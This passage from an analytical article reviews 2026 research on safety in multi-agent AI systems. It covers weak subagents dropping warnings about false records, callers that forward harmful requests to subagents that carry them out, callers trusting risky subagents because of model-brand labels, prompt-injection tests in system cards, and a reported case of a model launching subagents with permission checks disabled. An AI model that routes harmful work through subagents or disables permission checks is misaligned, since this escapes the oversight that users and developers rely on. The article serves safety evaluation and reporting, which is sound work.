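Developers also can't easily tell in advance which models are weak. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the caller in the test program, the system failed on 98 questions with GPT-4o mini as the subagent, 118 with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 148 with gpt-oss-20b. The paper says failures rise steadily as the subagent gets weaker, but gpt-oss-20b is much newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo, so a developer who picked a subagent by age could easily have chosen the worst of the three.

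### Lost warnings and fewer checks

One proposed cause is that the subagent omits signs of a problem from its report. On type B records in Claude Code, when the strong model read the files itself, it mentioned in all 180 runs that the record looked suspect. The weaker subagent's report included this warning in only 96 of 180 runs. The system gave the false answer in 54 of the 84 runs without the warning (64%) and 21 of the 96 runs with it (22%), so the caller also contributed to the errors.

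The type A results fit this explanation less well. The subagents left out the warning even more often, in 125 of 180 runs, but the system failed in only 16 of those runs (13%), compared with 4 of the 55 runs that kept the warning (7%). That difference could be chance. It is also only a correlation, because nobody controlled which reports kept the warning. Records that were hard to recognise may have produced both the missing warnings and the wrong answers. Inserting or deleting the warning in otherwise identical reports, as in the replays described earlier, would separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the records.

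The other proposed cause is that a caller checks less once it has delegated. On type B records, Claude Opus 5 averaged 6.3 turns with tool calls when it read the files itself and 3.2 when it delegated. Wang and Mannby call this a hypothesis because the caller that delegated both took fewer turns and had different material to look at. They say a proper test, which they haven't run, would keep the delegation and either force or forbid one check of the original record.

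The turn counts have a more basic problem. In Claude Code, the delegating caller had no file tools, so it couldn't have opened the original record. Part of the drop from 6.3 to 3.2 turns therefore follows from the design. A caller in normal use keeps its tools and might check more often.

Access to the original source seems to matter a great deal. In a simulated chain, five strong models repeated a false claim in 751 of 757 trials when they received only a report from a model that had already accepted it. When they also received the source, they made no errors in 780 trials. The first result is weak evidence about their judgement, because nothing they received contradicted the report.

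Simple precautions also worked in a small test in one of the real products. Without them, the system failed in 15 of 40 runs. Requiring the subagent to quote the original record reduced failures to 3, and adding a checker that was told only that the files might be unreliable reduced them to 1. The system had no failures when the caller was instructed to read the record itself. Forty runs are too few to rank the three precautions, and the test didn't measure how often a checker given this warning rejects genuine records.

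### Refusals that change with the model's role

In these experiments, a subagent as strong as the caller added almost no failures, but this doesn't carry over to every kind of safety. *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models would refuse 49 harmful requests. Each model was tested first alone and then as a caller that could pass the work to a subagent running on the same model. A judge based on GPT-4o scored the results.

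| Model | Complied fully when asked directly | Caller passed on the harmful request | Subagent carried out its instructions fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.4% | 6.1% | 4.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.5% | 16.3% | 20.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.5% | 2.0% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5 | 22.5% | 2.0% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 14.3% | 30.6% | 63.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30.6% | 65.3% | 77.6% |

Ying and colleagues compare the first column with the last and conclude that delegation greatly increases harm for most of the models. I think they overstate the increase for some of them. The last column counts subagents that did everything their instructions asked, but the caller had often removed the harmful part first. GPT-5's caller passed on a harmful request in only one of the 49 tasks, so much of the 36.7% may be harmless work. The researchers' interpretation is that the callers often removed the harm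 incompletely. The callers' instructions also included pressure to finish, such as a deadline. The researchers describe this pressure only for the delegated conditions, so it could explain part of the increase.

The result for DeepSeek-V3.2 holds despite the first objection. Its caller forwarded the harmful request in 32 of the 49 tasks, and the subagent refused or only partly complied in 6 tasks overall. The subagent therefore fully carried out at least 26 harmful requests (53% of tasks), well above the 30.6% for direct requests. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the pair was safer than the single model because the caller refused more often and the subagent could also refuse.

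A model's refusal rate can also change with its position in a system. GPT-5 fully complied with 22.5% of the requests when asked directly, but fully carried out 61.2% of the tasks as a subagent under a more permissive caller. A fix can also help one system and hurt another. Making callers accountable for what they delegated cut DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of passing on harmful requests from 65.3% to 6.1%, but raised GPT-5's rate of full execution from 36.7% to 53.1%.

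Theory gives no reason to expect a system to be safe just because its parts are. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) argue that agents which are each provably safe can still be unsafe as a group, and they cite an older result by McCullough that connecting two secure computer systems can produce an insecure one. In a hypothetical case, one agent can read medical files but can't send messages, and another can send messages but can't open files. Neither can leak a file alone, but a caller can leak one by copying text from the first agent to the second. The theoretical result shows that such combinations exist, but not how common they are in practice.

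A system can therefore fail more or less often than its weakest agent. In Claude Code, the system did much better than its weak reader on type B records, while DeepSeek-V3.2 paired with itself did worse than either agent would have done alone.

### Which subagent the caller trusts

With several subagents, safety also depends on whose advice the caller follows. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces TrustFork, a benchmark in which a caller works with four subagents, one of which has a risky goal. It covers 1,890 tasks and 16 combinations of a calling model and the software that runs it.

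When another subagent contradicted the risky advice, callers still acted on that advice in an average of 72.0% of cases, ranging from 48.0% to 100.0% across systems. The risky subagent kept its influence after a contradiction in only 760 of the paper's 27,826 valid runs. More often, the caller never received any contradicting evidence. When callers had to consult all four subagents, a safer response was available in 84.0% of the tasks where one response recommended something dangerous, but it decided the outcome in only 25.0%.

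The model-family labels that the software displayed also made a difference. Callers obtained the risky subagent's response in 25.9% of tasks when the labels were truthful and in 74.6% when they were reversed. The labels may not explain the whole increase, because in the examples that Mao and colleagues print, the altered label came with a different set of subagents.

Hiding the labels was the most consistent of the three defences, although it was tested with only one calling model. Certifying that the labels were genuine increased the harm at the end of the task in all three software environments, perhaps because it gave the caller more reason to rely on them. The software also determined what the caller could learn. A safer response reached the caller in 65.6% of tasks in one environment and 20.0% in another.

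### What a safety report should name

A reader can't apply a safety result to a system without knowing which models it contained and what each one did. These details fit in a short table for the Claude Code experiment.

| What to name | In the Claude Code experiment |
|---|---|
| Caller | Claude Opus 5 |
| Model that reads the files | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Who can open the originals | The subagent only |
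| What the subagent receives | A request written by the caller |
| Checkers and substitute models | None in the main runs |
| Material tested | Each type of false record, with separate results |

Changing only the second row from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Claude Opus 5 reduced failures on type B records from 75 to 0. A report that named only the product and the caller would have omitted the most important detail, the reader.

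Substitute models need a row because the model that answers isn't always the one the tester chose. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Claude Code automatically sent prompts flagged by Claude Fable 5's safeguards to Claude Opus 4.8, which answered instead. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the answer, so an evaluator who didn't search the logs would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's replies. Through the API, a flagged prompt got a refusal unless the evaluator had turned on a fallback.

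### What recent system cards name

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Two cards from September 2026 give only some of these details.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two configurations with the same weights and different safeguards, and it states that each section identifies the one evaluated. It reports results on malicious instructions hidden in content separately for coding, computer use and browsing, which is useful to a developer whose calling model reads outside content itself. The capabilities chapter has a section on multi-agent systems but the agentic safety chapter does not, though its coding tests may include some. The card does report that, in very rare cases during internal use, the model launched subagents with permission checks disabled.

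Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, the caller in the Claude Code experiment, also includes tests of resistance to hidden instructions. Those tests were of Claude Opus 5 itself, so they can't show what happens when Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the files and reports back.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) goes further in testing a whole product. An appendix covers "dots", always-on agents that often delegate to subagents, and compares the same model in the dots software and in Codex. In a test with a message board full of improper instructions, GPT-6 Astra engaged with the board in 27% of the main runs, but never in the dots software, which has a stricter policy on contact with outside agents. It followed none of the improper instructions in either setting.

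The appendix describes dots as "powered by GPT-6 Astra" but doesn't specify whether the subagents run on the same model. If they run on a smaller one, the results for GPT-6 Astra as a reader don't cover them. OpenAI acknowledges a related gap in its measurements of unintended communication between agents. They exclude agents that work for the same user in the same Codex session software, although OpenAI noticed such communication in internal testing. The card's section on simulated internal coding work doesn't name the language model that produced the tool replies, although other parts of the card name the models that served as monitors.

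Results for a subagent's model can also go out of date separately from the caller's. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an October 29, 2026 update to the GPT-6 Luna card, less than six weeks after the company first reported on that model. A developer who tested an assistant in September with GPT-6 Luna as its page reader may therefore need to repeat the tests.
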